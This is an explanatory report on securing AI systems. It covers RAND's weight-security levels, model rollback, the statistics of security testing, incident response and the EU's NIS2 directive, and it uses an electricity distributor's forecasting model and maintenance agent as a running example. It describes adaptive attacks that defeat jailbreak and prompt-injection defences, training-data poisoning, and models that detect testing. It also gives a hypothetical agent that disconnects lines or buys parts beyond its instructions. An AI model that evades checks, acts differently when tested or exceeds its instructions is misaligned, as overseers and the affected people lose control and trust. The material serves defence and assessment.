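
RAND consulted 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal an AI model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. The experts estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one. RAND then defined five security levels, each of which should probably stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before. A laboratory at one level also needs every measure from the levels below.

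| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept on servers and off staff computers; outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard; several people authorise sensitive actions | 2 |
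| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; encryption that protects weights in use | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone | 8 |

The limit on outgoing data works because the largest models are so big. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the only link out of the secure area carries one megabit per second. Copying them would take

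8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days

That gives the defenders three months to notice the weights being copied out. The same link could carry about 31 written answers a second, at 4,000 bytes each. A popular service might need a link a hundred times faster, which could carry the weights out in about 22 hours. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting the link's speed. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it would be ineffective and do serious harm to legitimate use. On these figures, both could be right, depending on how many customers the secure area serves.

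The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. The experts largely agreed on the first two security levels, but their views on the top ones ranged from the belief that SL3 is sufficient against every attacker to the belief that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The higher levels are therefore informed judgements that nobody has been able to test fully.

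RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. An industry group has since begun working out what it would require. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), was published in March with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

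The draft would keep the most sensitive weights in a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Large transfers between sites would use encrypted disks, which might make it impractical to train one model across several data centres. The isolated network is for research and internal use, and the draft offers no solution for a laboratory that also wants to sell access to the same model. Thiergart and colleagues also acknowledge that private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help, and that nobody can yet reliably detect data poisoned by a skilled attacker. Some of the work has to start years ahead, because laboratories cannot quickly redesign buildings or chips.

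Few companies need anything like this. An attacker would want the distributor's forecasting model mainly to rehearse an attack, and ETSI asks only for "proportionate" protection of confidential weights. The basic measures of SL1 and SL2 would be sensible for the distributor, especially since they also protect the household meter data. RAND's levels do not apply to published weights, which anyone can copy, and they do not measure protection against poisoning or prompt injection.

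### Where the laboratories stand

Little public evidence shows which level any laboratory has reached. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, a member of the group behind the SL5 draft says that the levels are not publicly stated and offers only a personal estimate. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3 but cites no evidence for this.

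The essay does point to some stronger measures. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it allowed only approved programs to run on certain systems, which is an SL4 measure. It also limited outgoing data, but through network settings rather than the hardware SL4 calls for.

Other evidence is less reassuring. The essay lists three lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. A misconfigured system revealed information about an unreleased model, Mythos Preview. The company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, and in April an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. None of these was a reported theft of weights, and using a model is different from copying it. But SL3 should cover weaknesses like the contractor's access. The FAR.AI talk also says that researchers sometimes still kept weights on laptops, which would fail SL2. Because the levels are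 cumulative, a laboratory could have several SL4 measures and still fall short of SL3.

Promises to improve are voluntary and partly conditional. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the version released in February makes some measures, including RAND security levels, depend on whether other companies match them. Anthropic argues that falling behind less careful rivals would be bad for safety. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that a company should try hard to do at least what it says everyone should be required to do. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans.

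Protecting weights does not protect the knowledge needed to build a similar model. RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), lists 44 ways to steal training methods and other know-how. This know-how is harder to contain than weights, because someone can pass on an important idea in a brief conversation.

### How to roll back

A company that discovers a poisoned model or a harmful update needs to return to a version that worked. ETSI requires deployers to prepare recovery plans for attacks on AI systems, but only recommends making sure they can restore a known good state. A company that takes security by design seriously should treat the recommendation as a requirement, since a recovery plan is of little use without a working version to restore.

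The distributor should save the agent's weights together with its standing instructions, its permissions and the manuals it can search, because the agent's behaviour depends on all of them. ETSI recommends that developers log every change to a system's instructions. This log helps an investigator find out when the behaviour changed.

With a hosted model, the customer cannot save the weights. If the provider replaces the model, the customer can go back only if the provider still runs the old version. ETSI recommends that developers offer numbered versions and early access to new ones. The distributor should ask for a guaranteed period when both the old and new versions are available. The provider may charge for this, because it has to keep computers running for the older model. The overlap should last only as long as testing requires, because the old version may lack a security fix.

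Poisoning makes it harder to choose which copy to restore. If false meter readings began in March and an engineer noticed them in September, any version trained in between may have learned from them. The distributor would need a copy from February and a way to remove the false readings before retraining. Monthly copies of a small forecasting model cost almost nothing to store, but each copy of a leading language model can take up terabytes.

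The distributor also needs a way to work without AI. CISA recommends setting thresholds in advance at which a system returns to conventional automation or manual control. The distributor could switch to a simple forecast based on similar days in earlier years whenever the model's error stayed above a set limit. Planners would need to practise using the simple forecast. Because it would be less accurate, they would also need to leave larger safety margins and postpone some maintenance.

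Old copies of a model need the same protection as the live one. RAND lists less secure duplicates of sensitive data among the ways attackers bypass a company's main defences. ETSI also requires companies to securely delete a model's data and configuration when they retire it. The distributor therefore has to decide which is the oldest version it might need to restore, and destroy anything older.

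## How to test security claims and handle incidents after release

So far the distributor's safeguards exist only in its design. An assessor, who may be an internal auditor, a customer or a regulator, has to find out whether the distributor built them and whether they work. The usual evidence is a report of tests in which no attack succeeded.

### What zero failures can prove

Suppose a system passes 300 tests without failing. If every test has the same chance *p* of failure, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

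(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01, or 1%

Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, approximates the upper limit on the failure rate as 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the same rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because it has never gone wrong.

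A service that handles a million requests a day would fail 10,000 times a day at a failure rate of 1%. Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the upper limit on that rate to one failure a day.

Those figures hold only if the tests resembled everyday requests. If the testers used attacks, the limit applies to attacks, so with 1,000 attacks among the million requests, about ten could succeed.

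Repeating the same tests can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The clean result for Claude Code that Heaton described came from 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If all 720 runs are treated as independent, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.4%. But if a scenario tends to end the same way every time, the evidence is closer to 72 trials, and the limit is about 4%.

The limit also covers only the kinds of attack that the testers sampled, and no formula can correct for that. A system that resisted 300 attacks in English might fail against the first one in Welsh.

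### Why testers must adapt to the defence

Testing a system against a fixed list of attacks can make it look far more secure than it is, because a real attacker studies why an attempt failed and changes the next one.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences against adversarial inputs, all from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Standard attacks follow the gradient, which shows how the loss changes as the input changes. Seven of the nine defences relied on making the gradient missing, random or useless. The attacks then failed, although inputs that fooled the model still existed.

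Athalye and colleagues designed a new attack for each kind of obstacle. Some defences cleaned up every image with a step that had no usable gradient. Since the cleaned image was nearly the same as the original, the attackers could calculate the gradient as if the step changed nothing. Where a defence added randomness, they averaged over many random versions. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training held up as they had claimed.

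The 2018 paper also lists signs that an attack was not working properly. An attacker who knows everything about a model should do at least as well as one who knows almost nothing. If the attacker with full knowledge does worse, the testers have probably run that attack badly. An attacker who can change an image without limit should succeed every time, so a lower success rate is also suspicious.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that many developers of defences for language models had repeated this mistake, typically by testing with old attacks or a weak automated search. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections by trying inputs, scoring the results, and keeping and revising what worked. All 12 defences failed. More than 90% of attacks succeeded against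 most of them, although the original tests had mostly shown attack success rates near zero.

Human testers still did better than the automated attacks. On a selection of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while testers from a competition with more than 500 participants collectively succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and sometimes let them see a filter's confidence score, so the success rates show that determined attackers can break these defences, but not how often ordinary criminals will. The researchers still consider filters useful against cruder attacks.

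*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that blocked most fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the adaptive-attack figure comes from 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable, while the fixed-attack figure comes from 420.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from nine protected set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only defence that held used ordinary code to check each reply before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit on the leak rate at 0.02%, but it does not strictly apply because each attack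 built on earlier ones. A better reason for confidence is that a program can reliably recognise some secrets, such as a known password, although it could not recognise every false work order in the same way.

It is less certain how well restrictions on an agent's actions, such as those in CaMeL, withstand determined attackers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing them with attacks that use full knowledge of their rules, including attempts to trick the person who approves actions. In June 2026, it described the outcome of a strong test of this kind as unknown.

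### Evidence worth asking for

An assessor learns most from records the company needed to do the work, because those records are harder to produce just for an audit.

| Ask for | Good evidence | Sign of a paper exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Threat table | Revisions that match changes to the system | One version, dated just before the audit |
| Attack results | The number of attempts, the attacks that worked, and results without the defence | A single score of zero |
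| Testers' instructions | Testers knew the defence and had time to revise their attacks | Testers ran a public list of old attacks |
| Effect on normal work | The share of ordinary tasks the protected system completes | No figures |
| Agent's permissions | A list taken from the live system | A policy that promises least privilege |
| Known flaws | An owner, a fix and a repeat test for each one | No flaws found |
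| Recovery | A timed record of staff restoring the system | A plan that nobody has practised |

Results without the defence matter because the model may already resist the attack. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so even a useless filter would have scored almost perfectly. *PIArena* (2026) found that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others, so a good score on a single benchmark is weak evidence.

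*RAISED* (2026), which presents a way of training agents to resist prompt injection, gives an example of an honest security claim. The researchers claim protection only against fixed attacks. They also ran an adaptive attack program, which made no progress against most of the set-ups, but they did not count this as evidence of security because the program's search may have failed.

The assessor should also follow one threat through the live system. For the distributor, that could mean emailing a harmless test instruction to the maintenance desk, then finding the email in the log and checking what stopped the order. Testing the model on its own can miss attacks that combine several weaknesses. The law firm Burges Salmon describes an attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in which CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking. It worked about half the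 time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

### What to log and watch after release

Tests before release take place in controlled conditions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, points out that a model can answer the same request differently each time, and that some models detect when someone is testing them. Companies therefore need to keep measuring a system while people use it.

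Handling an incident depends on logs. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends recording the time, the user, the full prompt and reply, the model version, the documents retrieved and every use of a tool. An investigator can't recover a lost reply by asking the question again, because the model may answer differently. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man warns smaller organisations that without such logs it can be hard to prove what data an intruder reached.

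Complete logs also create a risk because they may contain private emails or household data. The distributor should decide in advance how long to keep the logs and who may read them, and should store them where the agent cannot change them.

Drift is a gradual change in a system's inputs or results. It may come from poisoning or from an innocent cause, such as more people buying electric cars. Comparing each month only with the one before can miss a slow change, so the distributor should also compare its forecasts with those from a fixed earlier period. Monitoring for misuse means looking for other patterns, such as a user sending thousands of similar requests in order to copy a model, or an agent repeatedly trying to use a forbidden tool.

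An alarm is useful only if someone acts on it. One participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring found an anomaly. The distributor can avoid this by deciding in advance who responds to each alarm and what they do first.

### Reporting flaws in models

Outsiders also find flaws and need somewhere to report them. Under coordinated disclosure, which is common for ordinary software, the finder tells the maker privately, gives them a limited time to fix the flaw, and may then publish it.

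AI companies have adopted vulnerability disclosure unevenly. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no public reporting channel. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. The policies accepted reports of model theft 90% of the time and prompt injection 71% of the time, but jailbreaks only 27% of the time.

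In August 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Most of their programmes required finders to sign broad secrecy agreements, and the developers graded the severity themselves. Anthropic's newer channel for jailbreaks that assist cyberattacks requires no such agreement and allows publication once Anthropic and the finder have agreed on the timing. Google has argued that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing them takes lengthy work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can block some whole classes of jailbreak using a few examples. Both have an interest in better access because they work at organisations that do AI safety research, and Gleave's also tests models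 for developers, but readers can easily verify that the channels are missing.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, note that someone who finds a flaw shared by several models might have to fill in forms for a dozen organisations. Their tool, FLARE-AI, prepares one report for all of them, although in July 2026 it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few. One destination is CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Its experts can give a flaw a public identifier and arrange for the affected companies to be told, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

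Britain's NCSC and AI Security Institute stress that a reporting programme doesn't make a model secure by itself, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They advise developers to fix known weaknesses before inviting more reports. The distributor needs only a published contact address and a contract that requires its provider to report relevant flaws to it.

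### Attack, fault or an agent exceeding its instructions

When an AI system does something harmful, the cause may be an attacker, a fault, or an agent that went beyond what its user asked. *AIR* (2026) explains that the cause is hard to identify for agents because the same action can be right or wrong depending on what the user intended, and its effects can build up across several tools.

An experiment can often show whether a particular input caused an AI agent's bad action. Suppose the distributor's agent drafts an order to disconnect a line that nobody mentioned, and the log shows that it had just read an odd email. Investigators rebuild the situation in a sandbox, with the same model version, instructions and documents, and run it 50 times with the email and 50 times without. If the bad order appears 20 times with the email and never without it, the email almost certainly caused it. Zero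 in 50 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, far below the 40% seen with the email. The email's wording and sender should then show whether someone planted the instruction.

If the order appears just as often without the email, the investigators should look for a fault such as an incorrect equipment record. If the records are correct, they should compare the user's request with the agent's actions. An agent that was told to draft an inspection and also ordered £5,000 of parts exceeded its instructions, and the remedy is to remove or limit its power to buy. With a hosted model, investigators can run the experiment only if the provider still runs the version involved.

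The logs may contain the malicious instruction, which could also mislead an AI tool that investigators use to read them. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends running such tools in isolation.

### Cutting off access and restoring a model

The company should start limiting the damage before it has diagnosed the incident, but published advice differs on what to do first. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends copying evidence before containment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends starting with containment by revoking the agent's passwords and access keys, blocking its outgoing connections and making shared storage read-only. Containing the agent first is safer if it can still act, and these steps need not destroy evidence. Staff should copy the evidence before they clear the agent's memory or replace any files.

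Replacing the model may not end the incident, because a malicious instruction can survive in the agent's memory, document store or startup instructions. A restored agent can also pick it up again from another agent that shares its data. Investigators should therefore record hashes of all these parts and rebuild each one from a trusted copy. The agent's login must never be able to delete the backups.

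How an organisation responds to an incident also depends on which parts of the system it controls. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that deployers disable affected connections and applications, while providers may block access, stop further training or return to an earlier model. In critical infrastructure, the service has to continue during an incident, so *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in that field, includes manual operation and coordination with suppliers in incident response.

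### A suspected poisoning, from first sign to repair

Suppose that in September an automatic check flags one of the distributor's 150 districts. Over four weeks, demand measured at the substation has exceeded the forecast by an average of 0.4 megawatts. Daily errors there normally have a standard deviation of 0.6 megawatts. If they were independent, a 28-day average would typically differ from zero by 0.6/√28 ≈ 0.11 megawatts. An average more than three times that size is unlikely to be chance, even among 150 districts.

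The duty engineer declares an incident before anyone knows the cause. Planners switch that district to the simple backup forecast, which has a larger safety margin. They calculate it from substation measurements because the household meter readings are now suspect. The company's lawyers check whether a legal reporting deadline has started.

The technical team stops the monthly retraining, which could teach the next model the same error. It copies the current model, the training data and the access logs, and records their hashes.

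The team then compares the power flowing through the substation with the total from customers' meters. The two figures matched until March, after allowing for normal losses. Since then, the meter total has been about 1 megawatt too low on weekday evenings. A change in customers' habits would have affected both figures equally, so it can't explain the gap. The shortfall comes from 800 of the district's 4,000 meters, each of which reports about half its usual evening use.

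A manufacturing fault is still possible, so technicians test 20 of the 800 meters. All 20 measure correctly, which suggests that the readings change after they leave the meter. The team checks the server that collects the readings and finds a script that has halved them every weekday evening since 3 March. An intruder used a contractor's stolen password to install it.

This proves tampering but not its purpose. The intruder may have wanted to lower some electricity bills and poisoned the forecasting model by accident. To confirm that the false readings caused the model's error, the team trains two copies with identical settings, one on the data as recorded and the other on data with the false readings replaced by estimates from substation measurements. Only the first copy repeats the error.

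The team has to repair the server first because the model uses recent meter readings to make each forecast, so even a clean model would be wrong while the script kept running. The team disables the stolen login, changes the other passwords and rebuilds the server from a trusted copy. Once the live readings match the substation again, the team temporarily restores February's model and checks the retrained one against past measurements from every district.

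Planners run the new model beside the simple forecast for two weeks before relying on it. Fourteen good days are weak evidence, because a model that gives a bad forecast on up to 19% of days could still produce them. Planners therefore base their approval mainly on the check against past measurements.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends reviewing an incident within one to two weeks of resolving it. At the distributor's review, staff find a mistake in the threat table. Poisoning was ranked as less urgent on the assumption that an attacker would need to control many meters for months, but one stolen password was enough. They raise the threat's priority and warn other distributors that use the same collection software.

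## How to tell whether NIS2 already covers an AI company

When the distributor suspected that someone had poisoned its forecasting model, its lawyers checked whether a legal reporting deadline had started. NIS2 sets such a deadline only if the directive covers the company and the incident is significant. An electricity distributor can tell within minutes whether it is covered, but an AI company may struggle to tell because NIS2 has no category for AI.

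### The four steps of the scope test

NIS2, formally the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), applies to any company that meets the criteria in its articles. Member states must require those companies to submit their details for an official list.

The first thing to check is the type of service the company provides, because Article 2(1) limits NIS2 to the kinds of organisation named in two annexes. Annex I lists 11 sectors of high criticality, including energy, health and digital infrastructure. Annex II lists seven others, including digital providers and research. A company of any other kind is outside NIS2, however many people depend on it, apart from a few special cases such as organisations that a state has identified as critical under a related directive.

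The company must also be at least medium-sized. Deutsche Telekom's *NIS2 requirements for companies* puts the minimum for a medium-sized company at about 50 employees and €10 million in turnover or assets, and for a large one at about 250 employees, with financial limits as well. The staff of parent and sister companies normally count too, so a 20-person start-up that belongs to a large group may be big enough. Article 2(2) waives the size limit in some cases, for example if a company is a country's only provider of an essential service or if its failure could endanger public safety. But a ten-person AI company would still need to be of a listed type, even if every hospital in a country relied on it.

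The company must also provide its services or carry out its activities in the EU. Article 26 determines which member state supervises it. Most companies are supervised by the state where they are established, but cloud providers, data centres, search engines and several other digital businesses are supervised by the state where they mainly take their cybersecurity decisions. If one of these digital businesses has no EU establishment, it must appoint a representative in a member state where it offers services.

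Finally, Article 3 divides the covered organisations into essential and important entities. An Annex I organisation that is larger than medium-sized is an essential entity. Most others, including nearly all Annex II organisations, are important entities.

### Is a hosted model a cloud service?

NIS2 is most likely to cover an AI provider as a cloud computing service, a category listed under digital infrastructure in Annex I. Article 6(30) defines this as a digital service whose customers can manage computing resources on demand and reach them remotely. The resources must come from a shareable pool that can grow and shrink. The preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles, explains the main terms of the definition.

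| Term | Meaning in the preamble | Does a hosted model fit? |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand administration | Customers can obtain capacity, such as server time, without help from the provider's staff | Probably, if businesses open accounts and set their own usage; doubtful if people only type questions |
| Broad remote access | Customers connect over a network from ordinary devices | Yes |
| Scalable and elastic pool | The provider assigns and releases resources as demand changes | Yes, because it can put more chips to work at busy times |
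| Shareable | Customers share equipment, but the provider processes each one's work separately | Yes, because customers share one set of weights but receive their own answers |

A model that businesses can sign up for online and call from their own programs probably qualifies as a cloud computing service under NIS2. The preamble counts software, applications and services as computing resources, which weakens a company's possible objection that its customers buy answers and not computing resources. The preamble also lists software as a service as a form of cloud computing and states that new kinds of cloud service are expected to appear.

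A reasonable counterargument is that if the definition took in every application that runs on someone else's servers, it would cover most of the internet, and the annexes would hardly need separate entries for search engines and social networks. This argument is strongest for a consumer chatbot, whose users administer nothing, and weakest for a service that lets businesses reserve capacity or train their own versions of a model. No regulator appears to have published a ruling on this question, so a provider that treats itself as outside NIS2 is taking a legal risk.

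### Other ways in

Annex I also lists data centre providers, but the preamble excludes data centres that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. An AI developer that trains models in its own data centre is therefore not a data centre provider. If it rents space in someone else's data centre, the landlord may be one.

A managed service provider helps to install, run or maintain a customer's computer systems, on site or remotely. Hosting a model does not meet this definition, because the provider is running its own system. A firm that sets up an AI agent inside a hospital's network and keeps it running probably does. A company whose agent updates its customers' servers might too, since Article 6(39) covers "active administration" and does not require a person to carry it out. If the agent watches for intruders, the company may be a managed security service provider, which is also an Annex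 I category.

A chatbot that searches the open web before it answers might count as a search engine under NIS2, which takes its definition from another EU law. According to the Danish Agency for Digital Government, the service must let people search, in principle, all websites, or all those in one language, on any subject. A chatbot that answers only from its weights or from a company's own files does not qualify. Search engines are in Annex II, so a provider covered in this way would normally be an important entity.

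Annex II also lists research organisations. To qualify under Article 6(41), an organisation must have applied research or experimental development as its main goal and intend to exploit the results commercially. Of the five routes, only this one could cover a developer for training models, whether or not it hosts them. It suits a laboratory that mainly builds models to sell, but is a weaker fit for a company whose research merely supports a large online service.

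The route by which NIS2 covers a company affects the company's class more than which systems it must protect. Article 21 applies to the systems a covered company uses "for their operations or for the provision of their services". A cloud provider that also trains models should therefore protect its training servers as well as those that serve customers. But the preamble acknowledges that some companies have activities both inside and outside the directive's scope, so a provider could argue that a separate research network falls outside.

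### The test applied to four invented companies

An Austrian company with 300 employees, revenue of €80 million and one product, a hosted language model that businesses sign up for online, would probably be a cloud provider. Because it is larger than medium-sized, that would make it an essential entity under Austrian supervision. If a court decided that it was not a cloud provider, it might still be a research organisation, which would make it an important entity. If its main goal was running a service instead of doing research, however, it would be neither, and NIS2 would not cover it. The company could therefore face close supervision, light supervision or none, depending on how a court read the definitions of a cloud provider and a research organisation, which were not written with language models in mind.

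The second company, in Spain, has 80 employees and revenue of €15 million. It trains models and publishes their weights on another firm's download site, and it earns money by licensing larger versions. It hosts nothing, so it is not a cloud provider. Because it does its research for commercial gain, it is probably a research organisation and an important entity. A charity that released the same weights with no commercial aim would not be covered. A university would not be covered either, unless its government had used the option in Article 2(5) to include educational institutions.

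If NIS2 covered the Spanish company, the company would have to protect its own systems, for instance against an intruder who altered the weights just before release. It would not be responsible for the computers of everyone who downloaded the model. A business that hosts the published model for paying customers may itself be a cloud provider.

The third company is American, with 2,000 employees and no European office. It sells a hosted model, lets customers order in euros and names German businesses among its users. According to the preamble, euro prices and references to EU customers can show that a company offers services in the EU, but a website that Europeans can open is not enough. If the company is a cloud provider, it must appoint a representative, and the state where the representative is based will supervise the company. If it appoints nobody, any state where it provides the service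 may take legal action.

If the American company qualifies only as a research organisation, NIS2 would give no European authority clear power over it, even if it had just as many European customers. Research organisations do not have to appoint a representative, and they come under the member state where they are established, but this company is not established in any member state.

The electricity distributor is the simplest case, assuming it has more than 250 employees and operates in an EU country, since Britain has its own rules. Annex I lists electricity distributors, so the company is an essential entity whether or not it uses AI. Its duties cover the forecasting model and the maintenance agent because it uses both in its operations. Under Article 6, a computer system includes the data it stores and processes, so the duties also cover the weights and the meter readings.

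### What a covered company must do

Under Article 20, the company's management body, usually its board, must approve the security measures, oversee them and take training. States must make it possible to hold the board liable if the company breaches Article 21, but NIS2 does not require them to make managers pay for damage to third parties. If an essential entity misses a deadline for fixing faults, the authority can ask for its chief executive to be temporarily banned from managing the company.

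Article 21 lists the minimum measures:

- risk analysis and security policies
- incident handling
- backups, disaster recovery and crisis management
- supply-chain security
- security in buying, developing and maintaining systems, including the handling of vulnerabilities
- checks on whether the measures work
- basic security practices and training
- encryption, where appropriate
- staff security, access control and a record of assets
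- multifactor authentication and secure communications, where appropriate

The distributor's threat table, limits on its agent, saved copies of its model and recovery exercises would all count towards these. Nothing in the list is specific to AI. The measures must also be proportionate, taking into account the available technology, the cost, the company's size and how likely and severe an incident would be. NIS2 does not require a cure for prompt injection, because none exists. An authority could still object if a distributor let its agent issue disconnection orders without an engineer's approval, because the safeguard costs little and the possible harm is serious.

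The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets more detailed duties for cloud providers and some other digital businesses. They must analyse security requirements when they specify and design a system, test its security during development, and apply engineering principles such as "cybersecurity-by-design". An AI provider that counts as a cloud service therefore already has a legal duty in the EU to practise security by design. Some of the regulation's other requirements apply only "where appropriate", but a company that omits one must record why.

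### Checks on suppliers

NIS2 can also affect AI companies outside its scope, through their customers. Article 21(3) requires a covered company to consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier, the quality of its products and how securely it develops them. The distributor must consider these points for the provider of its maintenance agent, whether or not NIS2 covers that provider.

The duty is weaker for suppliers further up the chain. If the distributor had bought the agent from a software firm that used another company's model, only the software firm would be its direct supplier. The preamble says only that companies "could consider" risks from more distant suppliers. The distributor might then meet its duty without learning anything about how the model's developer trained it.

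The European Commission is more specific about the contracts that cloud providers and similar businesses sign with their suppliers. Where appropriate, these contracts should require the supplier to report incidents promptly and deal with vulnerabilities, and should give the customer a right to audit the supplier or see audit reports. When choosing suppliers, the customer must also consider whether it could avoid depending on just one. The distributor does not have to follow this list but could use it as a model for its own contract.

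Article 22 could help customers that are too small to bargain with a supplier. It allows national authorities, the Commission and ENISA to jointly assess the risks of a critical supply chain, and companies must then take the results into account. The preamble's criteria for choosing a supply chain include how heavily essential and important entities rely on a product and whether they have alternatives. A widely used language model could meet both criteria. These bodies could then examine a developer that no single customer could question, though the assessment would place no duties on the developer itself.

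### Deadlines and fines

A covered company must report each significant incident to the national incident response team or the authority. Under Article 23, the deadlines are:

| Deadline | What the company must send |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | An early warning that states whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | A first assessment of severity and impact, with any technical signs of the intrusion |
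| One month after the 72-hour report | A final report on the likely cause, the effects and the remedies |

If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the company sends a progress report then and submits the final report within a month of dealing with the incident. The response team should reply to the early warning within 24 hours where possible, and give advice if the company asks for it. Reporting does not in itself increase the company's liability.

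For breaches of Article 21 or 23, states must set the maximum fine for essential entities at €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or more. For important entities, the figures are €7 million and 1.4%. For the Austrian company, 2% would be €1.6 million, so the €10 million figure applies, which is an eighth of its revenue. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €400 million.

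Authorities can inspect and audit an essential entity at any time, but they act against an important entity only once they have evidence that it may have broken the rules. This difference matters for AI because outsiders rarely see evidence of a poisoned model or stolen weights.

### Stolen weights, poisoned models and prompt injections

Article 23 gives a general test for a significant incident. The incident must have caused, or be capable of causing, severe disruption or financial loss for the company, or considerable damage to others. For cloud providers and the other digital businesses it covers, the 2024 regulation replaces this with specific thresholds. If the Austrian company is a cloud provider, they would probably apply as follows:

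| Event | Significant? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes | Yes, unless the company had scheduled it | An outage needs no attacker to count |
| A thief copies secret weights | Yes | Theft of trade secrets, and malicious loss of confidential data |
| An intruder changes training data on the company's servers | Probably | Malicious damage to data behind the service |
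| The company trains on web pages that someone had poisoned | Unclear | Nobody altered data that the company already held |
| A prompt injection leaks one customer's files | Probably | Malicious loss of confidential data, with no minimum number of customers |
| The company blocks a prompt injection | No | A near miss, which it may report voluntarily |
| A user gets the model to write forbidden text | Usually not | No data or service is compromised |
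| An agent deletes files without any attack | Only above a threshold | The harm must be large in money, users or danger to health |

Theft of model weights is the clearest AI case. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value for that reason, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a closed model should qualify, but published weights cannot. The reporting threshold also includes incidents "capable of causing" the theft of trade secrets, so a company that finds an intruder on the server holding its weights may have to report before it knows whether the intruder copied anything. Imitating a model by sending it thousands of questions is harder to classify, because the imitator never obtains the stored weights.

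Poisoning through the web is hard to classify because the company stored exactly what the websites displayed. On a narrow reading, nobody has compromised its data. On a broader reading, the weights are also data behind the service, and the attacker has deliberately changed them, though indirectly. A backdoor in a released model would then be reportable even if nobody had ever used the trigger, because the threshold for malicious damage to data does not require harm to customers. The broader reading is untested, but it fits the purpose of the law better because authorities could warn others who had trained on the same pages. If the company found the backdoor before release, it would probably count only as a near miss.

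Prompt injection could require a provider to report many incidents a day. If 1,000 real attacks a day reached a provider's customers, 2.87% succeeded (the rate measured for GPT-6 Sol), and each success exposed some data, the provider would have about 29 significant incidents a day. The European Commission's rule on recurring incidents combines small incidents into one significant incident, but it does not merge many significant incidents into a single report. Authorities would need to let providers group the reports, or the important ones would be lost among the rest.

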